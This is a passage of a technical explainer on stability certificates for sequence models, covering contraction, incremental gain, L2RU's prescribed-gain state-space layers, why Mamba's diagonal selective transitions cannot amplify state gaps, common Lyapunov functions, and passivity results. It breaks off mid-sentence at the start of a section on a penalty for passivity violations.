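# Stability certificates for selective state-space models and attention

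## What a stability certificate states, and the case it already covers

A sequence model reads its input, such as the words of a text or the readings of a sensor, one item at a time. Earlier items can influence later outputs only through the model's state, which is the information it carries from each step to the next. The state is a fixed-size vector in a recurrent neural network, a matrix in some newer designs, and a cache with an entry for every past token in a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

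A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that a model has some stability property at every sequence length. Some certificates show that the model forgets its initial state. Others show that a small change in the input changes the output by a bounded amount. Testing can't establish either property, because it covers only the inputs and lengths tried. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) studies models that read order-book updates. These arrive in an endless stream, so a bound that holds only up to the training length is of little use. The need arose earlier in control engineering, where a controller works in a loop with a machine and can make the whole loop unstable if it amplifies its measurements too strongly.

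Control theorists have good stability certificates for many recurrent networks, and for state-space layers that multiply the state by the same matrix at every step. Stability is harder to certify when that matrix depends on the input, as in the Mamba architecture, or when the layer is softmax attention.

### Forgetting the start

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, write a general recurrent model as

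$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the input at step $t$, $x_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. The simplest useful example has a single number for its state:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,u_t, \qquad a = 0.9,\; b = 1.$$

It is a leaky running total. Each step keeps nine tenths of the previous state and adds the new input. The factor that multiplies the previous state, here 0.9, is called the transition.

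Run two copies of this recurrence on the same inputs from different starting states. The input terms cancel, and the gap between the copies shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. After 50 steps $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of it remains, about half a per cent. This is contraction. In the definition of Revay and colleagues, a model is contracting if any two runs on the same inputs, started from $a$ and $b$, satisfy

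$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le K \alpha^t |a - b|$$

for some $K > 0$ and some $\alpha$ in $[0, 1)$. The scalar recurrence meets it with $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$.

The constant $K$ matters once the state has more than one coordinate. Take the transition

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9, so every gap eventually shrinks toward zero. But a gap of 1 in the second coordinate carries over into the first and grows to about 19 by the ninth step before it starts to fall. Contraction is uniform when every step multiplies the gap by at most a fixed factor below 1. The matrix fails that test in ordinary distance but passes it under a better choice of measure, as the next part shows.

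Input-to-state stability concerns the size of a single run. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025), which credits the notion to Sontag and to Jiang and Wang, requires that

$$\|s(t)\| \le \beta(\|s(0)\|, t) + \gamma(\text{largest input so far}),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero with time and $\gamma$ grows from zero with the size of the inputs. For the scalar recurrence this reads $|h_t| \le 0.9^t |h_0| + 10 \max_s |u_s|$, since the weights $1, 0.9, 0.81, \dots$ add up to 10. Inputs no larger than 1 can therefore never hold the state above 10 for good. The same paper proves the property for the LSTM, an older gated recurrent network, whenever a two-by-two matrix built from bounds on each layer's gates has all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle.

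### Sensitivity to the input

A model can forget its start perfectly and still react wildly to its input. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point in defining its terms, and so does *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control. It takes only a small change to the scalar example to see it. Let

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + \sin(1000\,u_t).$$

Two runs on the same inputs approach each other exactly as before, and the state still ends up within 10 of zero. But if every input rises from 0 to 0.001, the sine moves from 0 to 0.84 and the state drifts to 8.4. Contraction doesn't limit this drift, because it only compares runs that share their inputs.

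The quantity that does settle it is the incremental gain, the largest ratio between the size of the difference of two output sequences and the size of the difference of the two input sequences, for runs with a common start. A sequence has more than one natural size. The energy norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps, and in that norm a gain of at most $\gamma$ means

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} |y_t - y'_t|^2 \le \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} |u_t - u'_t|^2 \quad \text{for every } T.$$

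The worst-step norm takes the largest single entry instead.

For the plain recurrence with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, and with the state as output, both gains equal $1/(1-a) = 10$. If the input changes by 1 at each of 50 steps, the worst-step ratio reaches 9.95 at the last output, while the energy ratio is 8.5. If the input changes by 1 at a single step, the worst-step ratio is 1 and the energy ratio is 2.3, because the energy ratio also counts the change that remains in later outputs.

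The choice of norm matters a lot for long sequences. An energy gain of 10 bounds the total disturbance in the output. If every input in a sequence of 10,000 steps changes by up to $\delta$, the input difference has energy norm up to $100\,\delta$, and the certificate alone guarantees only that a single output moves by at most $1{,}000\,\delta$. A worst-step gain of 10 would limit the same output to $10\,\delta$. Energy certificates suit physical systems, where disturbances are temporary, but a worst-step certificate is more useful for bounding the change at the ten-thousandth token of a text.

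Outside control theory, the same idea is called the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change for a function. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), distinguishes the global constant, which covers all inputs, from the local constant, which covers a stated set. The distinction matters for functions such as $x^2$, which has constant $2M$ on the interval from $-M$ to $M$ but no global constant, because its slope grows without limit. The incremental gain is the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from input sequence to output sequence, so bounding it at every length means bounding a function whose number of arguments grows with the length.

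### The proof when the transition is fixed

For a linear layer with constant matrices,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + D u_t,$$

there is a complete method, and it rests on a quadratic measure of the state. Look for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that $V(x) = x^\top P x$ shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the transition acts, which for one constant matrix comes down to the inequality $A^\top P A \prec P$ (the left side is smaller in every direction). Two runs on the same inputs differ by a vector that evolves under $A$ alone, so $V$ of the difference falls at every step. $V$ is called a quadratic Lyapunov function. In the two-coordinate example above, $P$ with 1 and 1000 on the diagonal works. It counts a gap in the second coordinate heavily enough that the later leak into the first no longer looks like growth, and in this measure the contraction is uniform.

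Adding the input takes one more idea. Treat $V$ as stored energy and require that it never rises by more than the input difference pays for:

$$V(\Delta x_{t+1}) - V(\Delta x_t) \le \gamma^2 |\Delta u_t|^2 - |\Delta y_t|^2.$$

Summing this inequality over all steps cancels everything on the left except the last value of $V$, which is never negative, and the first, which is zero for runs with a common start. This gives the energy-gain bound for runs of every length.

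The scalar recurrence shows the mechanism with nothing hidden. Write $e_t$ for the gap between two runs and $\delta_t$ for the difference of their inputs, so that $e_t = 0.9\,e_{t-1} + \delta_t$, and choose $V = 9e^2$ and $\gamma = 10$. The requirement becomes

$$9 e_t^2 - 9 e_{t-1}^2 \le 100\,\delta_t^2 - e_t^2.$$

Substituting for $e_t$ and collecting terms reduces the inequality to $0.9\,(e_{t-1} - 10\,\delta_t)^2 \ge 0$, which always holds. Summing over $t$ gives $\sum e_t^2 \le 100 \sum \delta_t^2$, a gain of 10. Equality holds when $e_{t-1} = 10\,\delta_t$, and a constant change in the input drives the gap toward this value, so 10 is the smallest possible gain.

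With matrices in place of numbers, the requirement becomes a single matrix inequality in $P$ and $\gamma$. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) states the bounded real lemma, the classical result that a linear layer with fixed matrices has an energy gain within $\gamma$ if and only if some positive definite $P$ satisfies the inequality. Standard solvers find the smallest such $\gamma$, which is the layer's exact gain. The certificate needs no data, since the inequality depends only on the layer's weights, $P$ and $\gamma$.

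Recurrent networks with nonlinear activations can be certified in the same way, though less tightly. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), a tutorial, adds a term to the inequality. This term is never negative because the slope of the activation function lies in a known range, and the condition remains a matrix inequality. Solving a matrix inequality at every training step takes a lot of computation. Revay and colleagues avoid this with a formula that turns any list of real numbers into network weights that satisfy the inequality, so the list can be trained by ordinary gradient descent without constraints. Their recurrent equilibrium networks include every stable linear system and every deep feedforward network as special cases.

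### What happens when layers are stacked

Real models have many layers, and the bound for them is no longer exact. If one layer multiplies a difference by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the pair multiplies it by at most $L_1 L_2$. If two functions act on the same input and the layer adds their results, their constants add. Luo and colleagues prove both rules. Most modern layers add their output to their input through a skip connection, which has constant 1, so a layer with gain $\gamma_i$ inside such a connection has gain at most $1 + \gamma_i$.

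Both rules are safe, but they can be very pessimistic, because the input that is worst for one layer is seldom worst for the next. Suppose the scalar recurrence with transition 0.9 feeds into another with transition $-0.9$. Each has gain 10, so the product rule certifies 100. But the first responds most to a steady change of input and the second to a change that alternates in sign, so the true energy gain of the pair is only $1/(1 - 0.81) \approx 5.3$. A bound's looseness is the ratio of the certified bound to the largest change that a search finds. Here it is 19 after two layers, even with a perfect search. Looseness gets worse with depth. Twenty-four layers with skip connections and an inner gain of 1 each get a certified gain of $2^{24}$, nearly 17 million.

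### L2RU, a deep model with a prescribed gain

L2RU is the clearest example of these tools applied to a deep sequence model. Its layers follow a common pattern for state-space models: a linear recurrence with fixed matrices, then a nonlinear function applied at each step, then a skip connection. A linear encoder precedes the stack and a linear decoder follows it. The user chooses a gain bound $\hat\gamma$ for the entire model before training, and the model's gain is at most $\hat\gamma$ for all values of the trainable parameters except a negligible set.

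Each linear recurrence gets a gain bound $\gamma_i$ through the bounded real lemma, and each nonlinear function has a known Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$. The composition rules then bound the gain of the stack by the product of the factors $\gamma_i \zeta_i + 1$ and the norms of the encoder and decoder. Massai and colleagues divide the decoder by this product and multiply it by $\hat\gamma$. The optimiser can choose the individual gains freely because this rescaling keeps the overall bound at $\hat\gamma$.

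There are two formulas for the linear recurrences. The first produces dense matrices and can represent almost every linear system within the bound whose state, input and output have equal size, including systems whose gain is arbitrarily close to the limit. The second keeps the transition diagonal, with complex entries inside the unit circle. It fixes $P$ from the transition, scales $D$ to a norm below $\gamma$, and then shrinks $B$ and $C$ together until the inequality holds. The diagonal transition lets a computer process a long sequence in parallel. However, this formula enforces a condition that is sufficient but not necessary, so it misses some systems that respect the bound.

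Massai and colleagues compared dense and diagonal recurrences on a purely linear task. They generated a stable target system with eight state variables and a true gain of 3, then trained both recurrences to imitate it under prescribed gains from 1 to 12, with five random starts for each. Every learned system stayed below its prescribed gain, as the theorem requires. The dense version had much lower error throughout and recovered the true gain once the prescribed gain was somewhat above 3. When the prescribed gain was exactly 3, the learned gain fell slightly short because the formula becomes numerically delicate near the limit. The diagonal version's gain remained well below 3 even when the prescribed gain was much higher.

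A gain limit allows long memory, provided the layer can lower its input weight. A transition $a$ near 1 forgets slowly but makes $1/(1-a)$ large, and a small input weight $b$ offsets this. With $a = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, the scalar recurrence has gain 1 and still holds 60 per cent of its state after 50 steps. In a separate test with targets of gain 3 and eigenvalues of magnitude up to 0.995, both versions did better when initialized with eigenvalues near the unit circle, and the dense version did badly otherwise.

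The evidence on nonlinear data is more limited. On Cascaded Tanks, a public benchmark of fluid levels in two connected tanks, the dense model reached a test error of 0.316 and the diagonal model 0.430, with about 1,400 parameters each. The diagonal model trained in 13 seconds and the dense model in 83. By the paper's estimate, these results would rank about 6th and 16th, respectively, among the benchmark's entries. The abstract claims better performance than existing state-space architectures, but a comparison between two versions of L2RU cannot support that claim. The gain was also trainable in this test, so the results do not show how much a tight prescribed gain budget reduces accuracy.

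Massai and colleagues bound the plain gain, the size of the output relative to the size of the input from a zero state. Sensitivity concerns the difference between two runs, which the incremental gain measures. In their architecture the same product bounds both gains, because the recurrences are linear and the nonlinear functions have global Lipschitz constants. The benchmark models, however, use gated linear units, which multiply one linear map of the input by a sigmoid of another. An ordinary unit of this type has an output no larger than a constant times its input, but it has no global Lipschitz constant. Unless the implementation restricts the units, the bound on the plain gain would still hold in those models, but the bound on the incremental gain would not.

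### From models to controllers

A prescribed gain is most useful inside a feedback loop. By the small-gain theorem, if a machine has energy gain $\hat\gamma$, its controller has energy gain $\gamma$, and $\gamma\hat\gamma < 1$, then finite-energy inputs produce only finite-energy signals throughout the loop. In *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) use L2RU as the controller. They fix its gain just below $1/\hat\gamma$ and then train for performance alone, with stability guaranteed throughout training.

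Zakwan and colleagues simulate four wheeled robots that must reach their goals while avoiding obstacles and each other. They report a gain of 18.573 for a robot and train a three-layer controller with a bound of about $1/18.57$. The robots reach their goals without collisions, and Zakwan and colleagues see no appreciable loss of expressive power from the constraint.

The weak point is the machine's gain, which someone has to supply. The printed robot model adds each velocity command to the current position. One short push therefore displaces the robot permanently, so an input of finite energy produces an output of infinite energy, and no finite gain exists. The gain of 18.573 must describe something more than those equations, perhaps a robot with an inner stabilising loop, and the guarantee depends on that figure being correct. The paper acknowledges that gains estimated from simulated data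 are lower bounds and do not suffice for a formal certificate.

In *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory*, Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead use the same kind of state-space layer to model the machine being controlled. They fit the layer to data from a motor, then compute a controller and a state estimator from matrix inequalities. Their proof requires input and output maps whose slopes have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. It guarantees stability for the fitted model, which applies to the real motor only to the extent that the fit is good.

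### The two layers that do not fit

In all of this the matrix $A$ is the same at every step. A selective layer computes it afresh from each input:

$$h_t = A(u_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(u_t)\,u_t, \qquad y_t = C(u_t)\,h_t + D\,u_t.$$

The sequence of transitions $A(u_1), A(u_2), \dots$ that an input sequence produces is its schedule. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced, is the best-known layer of this type. From each token it computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$, the timescale, and each number in its state then follows

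$$h_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t} h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta_t})\,c_t,$$

with a fixed decay rate $\lambda > 0$ and a target $c_t$ that also depends on the token. This is the form that Humphries and Midgley use; the released Mamba code has a slightly different input term. A large timescale overwrites the state with the target and a small one holds it. Selection is what lets the model skip an irrelevant word or keep a name for a thousand tokens. *Sessa* (2026) calls the extreme of holding "freezing time": with $\Delta_t = 0$ the state stays exactly as it was and nothing new enters.

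Softmax attention computes from each input a query $q_t = W_Q u_t$, a key $k_t = W_K u_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V u_t$, and returns a weighted average of the values so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Its state is the cache of all past keys and values, which gains an entry at each step and loses none. The softmax function on its own is tame: Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is $1/2$, where earlier papers had given 1. The layer around it multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, all of which come from the input. As with $x^2$, products of this sort have slopes that grow with their arguments, and attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

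### A changed state and a changed input

For the layer with fixed transitions, one function $V$ served for both forgetting and sensitivity. In a selective layer the two come apart. Take two runs of the recurrence above on the same inputs from different states. Both have the same schedule, and the gap $e_t$ obeys

$$e_t = A(u_t)\, e_{t-1}.$$

Whether the effect of the initial state fades depends on products of transitions. This is harder to determine than for a single matrix, because transitions that are each stable alone can produce growth when they alternate. However, no transition in the product depends on the gap.

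Now change the inputs from $\tilde u_t$ to $u_t$. The schedule changes with them, and the gap obeys

$$e_t = A(u_t)\, e_{t-1} + \big[A(u_t) - A(\tilde u_t)\big]\,\tilde h_{t-1} + \big[B(u_t) u_t - B(\tilde u_t)\tilde u_t\big].$$

The middle term, which is new, multiplies the change in the transition by the whole state $\tilde h_{t-1}$, however close the two runs were at the previous step.

In the scalar recurrence with a constant input term of 1, the state settles at 10. If a small change of input moves the transition from 0.9 to 0.89 without changing the input term, the state settles at 9.09 instead, a shift of 0.91. Changing the input term by the same 0.01 would shift the state by 0.1. With an input term of 10, the shift from the transition is 9.1, and the shift from the input term is still 0.1. A bound on sensitivity therefore requires a bound on the state, which in turn requires a bound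 on the inputs or some normalisation that keeps them in a fixed range. Input-to-state stability, which looked like a side issue for fixed transitions, becomes a step in the proof.

The separation holds only within one layer. In a stack, disturbing the state of the lowest layer changes that layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so the schedule above it changes too. Attention lacks the separation even within a layer. Its weights depend partly on the cached keys, so disturbing the cache changes the weights even if every later token stays the same.

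## When input-dependent transitions still forget

A selective layer forgets its initial state if the products $A(u_t)\cdots A(u_2)A(u_1)$ of its transitions shrink toward zero for every input sequence. This can fail even when each transition is stable on its own.

### Stable steps that grow when they alternate

Consider a layer whose tokens come in two kinds, with the transitions

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

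Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. If all tokens are of one kind, the layer forgets quickly. Ten applications of $A_1$ shrink any gap to at most 4 per cent of its size.

Alternating tokens have the opposite effect. Start with a gap of 1 in the first coordinate, written $(1, 0)$. The matrix $A_2$ halves the first coordinate and adds twice its old value to the second, which gives $(0.5, 2)$. Then $A_1$ adds twice the second coordinate to the first, which gives $(4.25, 1)$. The next pair of steps takes the gap to about $(19.1, 4.5)$. The product

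$$A_1 A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalue $(4.5 + \sqrt{20})/2 \approx 4.49$, so in the worst direction the gap grows about 4.5 times every two steps and about 1,800 times in ten.

Whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on the order of the tokens. Ten tokens of one kind followed by ten of the other shrink the gap to less than 0.2 per cent of its original size, while alternating the same twenty tokens can multiply it by more than three million. A test set in which the two kinds come in long blocks would not reveal this growth.

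### Why Mamba's transitions cannot do this

The gap in the example grows because each matrix moves part of it from one coordinate to the other. Mamba's transitions never do that. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) explains that the matrix $A$ that governs the decay is diagonal. The code stores the logarithms of the decay rates and sets each diagonal entry to minus the exponential of the stored value, so every entry is negative whatever values training produces. The timescale $\Delta_t$ is computed with the softplus function $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which is always positive. Each number in the state is therefore multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$, where $\lambda$ is its decay rate, and this factor lies between 0 and 1.

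Over $t$ steps these factors combine into

$$e^{-\lambda(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \cdots + \Delta_t)}.$$

Only the total of the timescales matters, not their order, so within one layer no input can make Mamba amplify a gap between two starting states. This holds for every set of weights, which makes it a data-free certificate, though a weak one because the gap may shrink very slowly.

### One flow, read at uneven times

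*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) starts from the same problem, that switching between stable matrices can cause divergence. It proves that bounded inputs give bounded outputs by treating the selective scan as samples of one continuous-time linear system with fixed coefficients.

The scalar form of Mamba's recurrence shows why this helps. Let the state follow the differential equation

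$$\frac{dh}{d\tau} = -\lambda\,(h - c_t)$$

for a duration $\Delta_t$, and then move on to the next token. The solution at the end of that duration is exactly the update given earlier, $h_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta_t})\,c_t$. A token sets the target $c_t$ and the length of time for which the state drifts toward it. The decay rate $\lambda$ is the same for all tokens.

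The bound on the state follows in one line. The two weights are positive and add up to 1, so the new state lies between the old state and the target. By induction,

$$|h_t| \le \max\big(|h_0|,\ \max_{s \le t}|c_s|\big).$$

If the state starts at zero and no target exceeds 3 in magnitude, the state's magnitude stays at or below 3 even after a million tokens, for any sequence of timescales. The argument does not require the timescale to have a positive lower bound that holds for every admissible input.

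This result extends beyond diagonal matrices. If a layer has any fixed stable matrix $A_c$ and one timescale per token, its transitions are the exponentials $e^{\Delta_t A_c}$, which commute. A quadratic function that decreases along the continuous flow decreases over every duration, so one function works for all schedules. The alternating pair above can't arise in this way because $A_1$ and $A_2$ do not commute. The argument requires interacting coordinates to share a timescale. Mamba meets this requirement because its coordinates do not interact.

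The released Mamba code departs from the exact solution in one place. Honarpisheh, Bozdag and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention*, follow the official implementation, which computes the transition exactly but gives the input term $g_t$ the simpler weight $\Delta_t$:

$$h_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,g_t.$$

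This is still a weighted average of the old state and a target, but the target is now $\Delta_t g_t/(1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta_t})$ instead of the exact solution's $g_t/\lambda$. The new target is the exact one multiplied by $\lambda\Delta_t/(1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta_t})$, which is 1.05 when $\lambda\Delta_t = 0.1$, about 1.6 when $\lambda\Delta_t = 1$, and 10 when $\lambda\Delta_t = 10$. The released version therefore has a bounded state only if the timescale is bounded above. Bounded inputs ensure this, since the softplus of a bounded number is bounded.

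Bounded outputs are also a weaker guarantee than a finite gain. In Mamba, the input matrix and the readout are both linear in the token, so the input term is quadratic in the token and the output is cubic. Even with the exact input weight, doubling the allowed size of the tokens multiplies the bound on the output by eight, so no fixed limit on the ratio of output size to input size holds for all inputs. The conference paper does bound the effect of a changed input. Its bound has two terms and grows linearly with the sequence length.

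### What is lost without a floor

A bounded state can still depend on its initial value for a very long time. If two copies of a layer with decay rate 1 read the same input from different initial states, a timescale of 0.001 at every token shrinks the gap between their states by about 0.1 per cent per token, and the gap halves after about 693 tokens. With a timescale of 0.0001, halving takes about 6,900 tokens. If the timescale starts at 0.5 and halves at every token, the timescales add up to 1, and the gap never shrinks below about 37 per cent of its initial size.

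Revay and colleagues use a definition of contraction in which a single factor $\alpha < 1$ must work for every input sequence. Without a floor on the timescale, no such factor exists, because for any $\alpha < 1$ a small enough timescale gives slower decay.

A limit on the size of the tokens creates a floor. Honarpisheh and colleagues write the timescale as $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{p + q\cdot u_t})$, with a trained number $p$ and a trained vector $q$. If the token has length at most $M_u$ and $q$ has length at most $M_q$, then

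$$\Delta_t \ge \ln\big(1 + e^{\,p - M_q M_u}\big).$$

With $p = -2$ and $M_q = 1$, the floor for tokens of length at most 3 is 0.0067, so a state coordinate with decay rate 1 has a half-life of at most 103 tokens. For tokens of length at most 8, the floor falls to 0.000045 and the half-life may reach 15,000 tokens. Each extra unit of token length multiplies the worst-case half-life by about 2.7, so the certified rate depends heavily on the assumed bound on token length.

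A floor on the timescale also limits how long the layer can retain information. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (2025) shows that the selective layer can dynamically counteract memory decay, which in the recurrence above would mean choosing a tiny timescale. With a floor of 0.0067, a coordinate with decay rate 1 keeps at most 0.12 per cent of a stored value after 1,000 tokens, while one with decay rate 0.01 could keep 94 per cent. The layer's guaranteed rate of forgetting is the smallest decay rate times the floor, so a designer who wants long memory has to make one of them small.

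The same product enters a statistical result by Honarpisheh and colleagues. They bound the difference between a selective model's average loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. Their bound depends on the spectral abscissa of the continuous-time matrix, which is the largest real part among its eigenvalues. For Mamba this is minus the smallest decay rate. Apart from an arbitrarily small correction, the bound uses the per-token factor

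$$\rho = e^{\,\text{floor} \,\times\, \text{spectral abscissa}}.$$

The length-dependent part of the bound levels off at $\rho/(1-\rho)^2$ if $\rho$ is below 1 and grows exponentially with sequence length if $\rho$ is above 1. For an abscissa of $-1$, the limiting value is about 10,000 with a floor of 0.01 and about a million with a floor of 0.001, so stability alone doesn't make the bound small. Honarpisheh and colleagues report that for long sequences, training can fail to stabilise an unstable model, which then generalises poorly. Their theorem concerns the average loss over a distribution of inputs and does not limit how a particular output responds to its input.

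### One quadratic function for every transition

Some selective layers have transitions that mix coordinates and do not commute. The standard certificate for these is a common quadratic Lyapunov function: a positive definite matrix $P$ and a factor $\rho < 1$ such that

$$A(u)^\top P\,A(u) \preceq \rho^2 P \quad \text{for every admissible input } u.$$

Each step then multiplies the function $V(e) = e^\top P e$ by at most $\rho^2$. The order of the transitions does not matter because the same function measures the gap before and after each one. In Euclidean distance, the gap after $t$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\rho^t$ times the starting gap, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$.

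Each matrix in the switching example has its own quadratic Lyapunov function. For $A_1$, $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$ works, and for $A_2$, $P = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ works. But if $V$ uses the $P$ for $A_1$, applying $A_2$ once to the gap $(1,0)$ raises $V$ from 1 to 40.25. No single $P$ works for both matrices, because a common function would rule out the growth that occurs when they alternate.

If the entry 2 in both matrices is replaced by a positive number $c$, a common function becomes available when $c$ falls below 0.75. Since $A_2$ is the transpose of $A_1$, the largest eigenvalue of $A_1A_2$ is the square of the greatest factor by which either matrix can stretch a vector. This eigenvalue equals 1 at $c = 0.75$. For smaller $c$, every step shrinks ordinary distance, so $P$ can be the identity. At $c = 0.7$, each step removes at least about 4 per cent of the gap. For $c$ above 0.75,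 alternating the two matrices produces growth.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, because some families of matrices shrink every gap in every order even though they have no common quadratic function. Checking a finite list of matrices covers infinitely many inputs if all the transitions lie within the list's convex hull, because the inequality carries over to weighted averages. Otherwise a proof needs some other description of the transitions the network can produce. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* gives common Lyapunov conditions for general input-dependent transitions and algorithms that extract a certificate's constants from trained weights.

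Mamba satisfies the inequality with $P$ equal to the identity. Its best factor is $\rho = e^{-\lambda_{\min}\Delta_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest decay rate and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the floor on the step size. Without a floor, $\rho$ is 1, and the inequality guarantees only that the function does not increase.

### The token as schedule and the token as input

A token does two jobs in a selective layer: it sets the transition, and it feeds new content into the state. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, give the two jobs separate symbols. Their model runs in continuous time:

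$$\dot h = A(\Delta, x)\,h + B(\Delta, x)\,u, \qquad y = C(\Delta, x)\,h.$$

The selection signal $x$ and the gate $\Delta$ determine the three matrices. The driving input $u$ enters the state through $B$. For a given selection signal, the model is linear in $u$, so the classical theory applies. Any condition that holds for all pairs $(x, u)$ also covers the case $x = u$, which occurs in Mamba.

Their stability theorem is a continuous-time version of the common Lyapunov condition. It requires a matrix $Q(t)$ whose eigenvalues always lie between two positive constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, and a rate $\delta > 0$, such that

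$$\dot Q + Q\,A(\Delta, x) + A(\Delta, x)^{H} Q \preceq -2\delta\,Q$$

for almost every time and every admissible value of $x$. The superscript $H$ denotes the conjugate transpose. The theorem also requires an upper limit $M_B$ on the norm of $B$. It then guarantees input-to-state stability with respect to $u$, uniformly over all admissible selection signals.

The proof follows the energy $V = \tfrac12 h^{H}Qh$. The matrix inequality makes $V$ fall at rate $2\delta$ when there is no input. The input can add at most a constant times $|u|\sqrt V$. Rewritten for $\sqrt V$, this is the inequality of a leaky running total, like the scalar recurrence with transition 0.9. Carrying the constants through gives

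$$|h(t)| \le \sqrt{\frac{k_2}{k_1}}\left(e^{-\delta t}|h(0)| + \frac{M_B}{\delta}\max_{s \le t}|u(s)|\right).$$

With $Q$ equal to the identity, $\delta = 0.1$, $M_B = 1$ and inputs no larger than 1, the state eventually stays within about 10 of the origin.

The theorem's hypotheses are more restrictive for Mamba than the word "global" implies. If one unit of time corresponds to one token, Mamba's $A(\Delta, x)$ is minus the timescale times the decay rates. With $Q$ equal to the identity, the matrix inequality then becomes $\lambda_{\min}\Delta \ge \delta$ for every admissible token, so the timescale again needs a floor. Mamba's $B$ is linear in the token, so the bound $M_B$ also fails for unbounded tokens. The theorem thus applies to a Mamba layer whose tokens have bounded size. It bounds the state of a single run, but not how far two runs on different tokens can separate.

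A companion theorem allows more general energy functions. Suppose a function $V$ lies between $k_1|h|^2$ and $k_2|h|^2$, and the system is strictly dissipative, meaning that $V$ increases by at most the energy the input supplies minus a loss of at least $\beta|h|^2$ per unit of time. When the driving input is zero, the state then decays exponentially at a rate of at least $\beta/(2k_2)$ for any selection signal.

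### Passivity and irreversible forgetting

In this theory, "whatever the input supplies" means the integral of $u \cdot y$, the product of input and output. A system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than this integral. The idea comes from physical systems, where $u \cdot y$ may be force times velocity and the integral is the work done on the system.

If one quadratic function $\tfrac12 h^{H}Q(t)h$ proves passivity for all selection signals and all driving inputs, then Zubić and Scaramuzza show that

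$$\begin{pmatrix} \dot Q + QA + A^{H}Q + 2\beta I & QB - C^{H} \\ B^{H}Q - C & 0 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0$$

must hold for almost every time and every admissible $x$. Here $\beta$ is the rate of strict dissipation, which may be zero. The zero in the lower right corner has a strong consequence. A matrix that is negative semidefinite and has a zero block on its diagonal must also have zeros beside that block, so $C = B^{H}Q$ for every $x$. In Mamba both $B$ and $C$ are linear in the token, with separately trained weights $W_B$ and $W_C$, and the condition becomes $W_C = QW_B$. Nothing in ordinary training enforces that equation. Zubić and Scaramuzza present their hypothesis as a strong assumption for exploring structure and do not claim that trained Mamba models satisfy it.

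One consequence is what Zubić and Scaramuzza call irreversible forgetting. Suppose $Q$ assigns zero energy to a state direction $v$, so $Qv = 0$. Then $Cv = B^{H}Qv = 0$, so no selection value can make the output depend on that direction. Without driving input, the energy cannot rise from zero, so the contribution of $v$ still has zero energy at later steps. Two runs with the same tokens whose states differ only by $v$ will therefore give the same outputs from then on. They also prove that the number of zero-energy directions never falls over time.

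The theorem implies that if a layer must keep a name for a thousand tokens and then use it, the name has to carry energy throughout the wait. The result is narrow, because irreversible forgetting can occur only in systems that are passive but not strictly dissipative. If the system is strictly dissipative, with $\beta > 0$, then $Q$ must be positive definite at almost every time, so there are no zero-energy directions.

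Another theorem concerns a layer whose selection signal stays fixed at zero. If the full layer is passive, this restricted system always has a smallest energy function, which is quadratic even when the gate jumps from one token to the next. The energy function can jump too, but only downward. Zubić and Scaramuzza use the result to explain the good behaviour of HiPPO, a widely used rule for initialising state matrices. In their toy simulations, states under HiPPO-style matrices lost energy slowly and steadily, while states diverged when the initial matrices had no valid quadratic function.

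### A penalty on violations

To apply the theory to real models, Zubić and Scaramuzza derive a discrete version for Mamba's scan. At each token the scan has a transition $F$, an input matrix $G$, a readout $C$ and a direct term $D$ from input to output. For a fixed $P$, the stored energy obeys the passivity inequality at that step for every state and input if and only if

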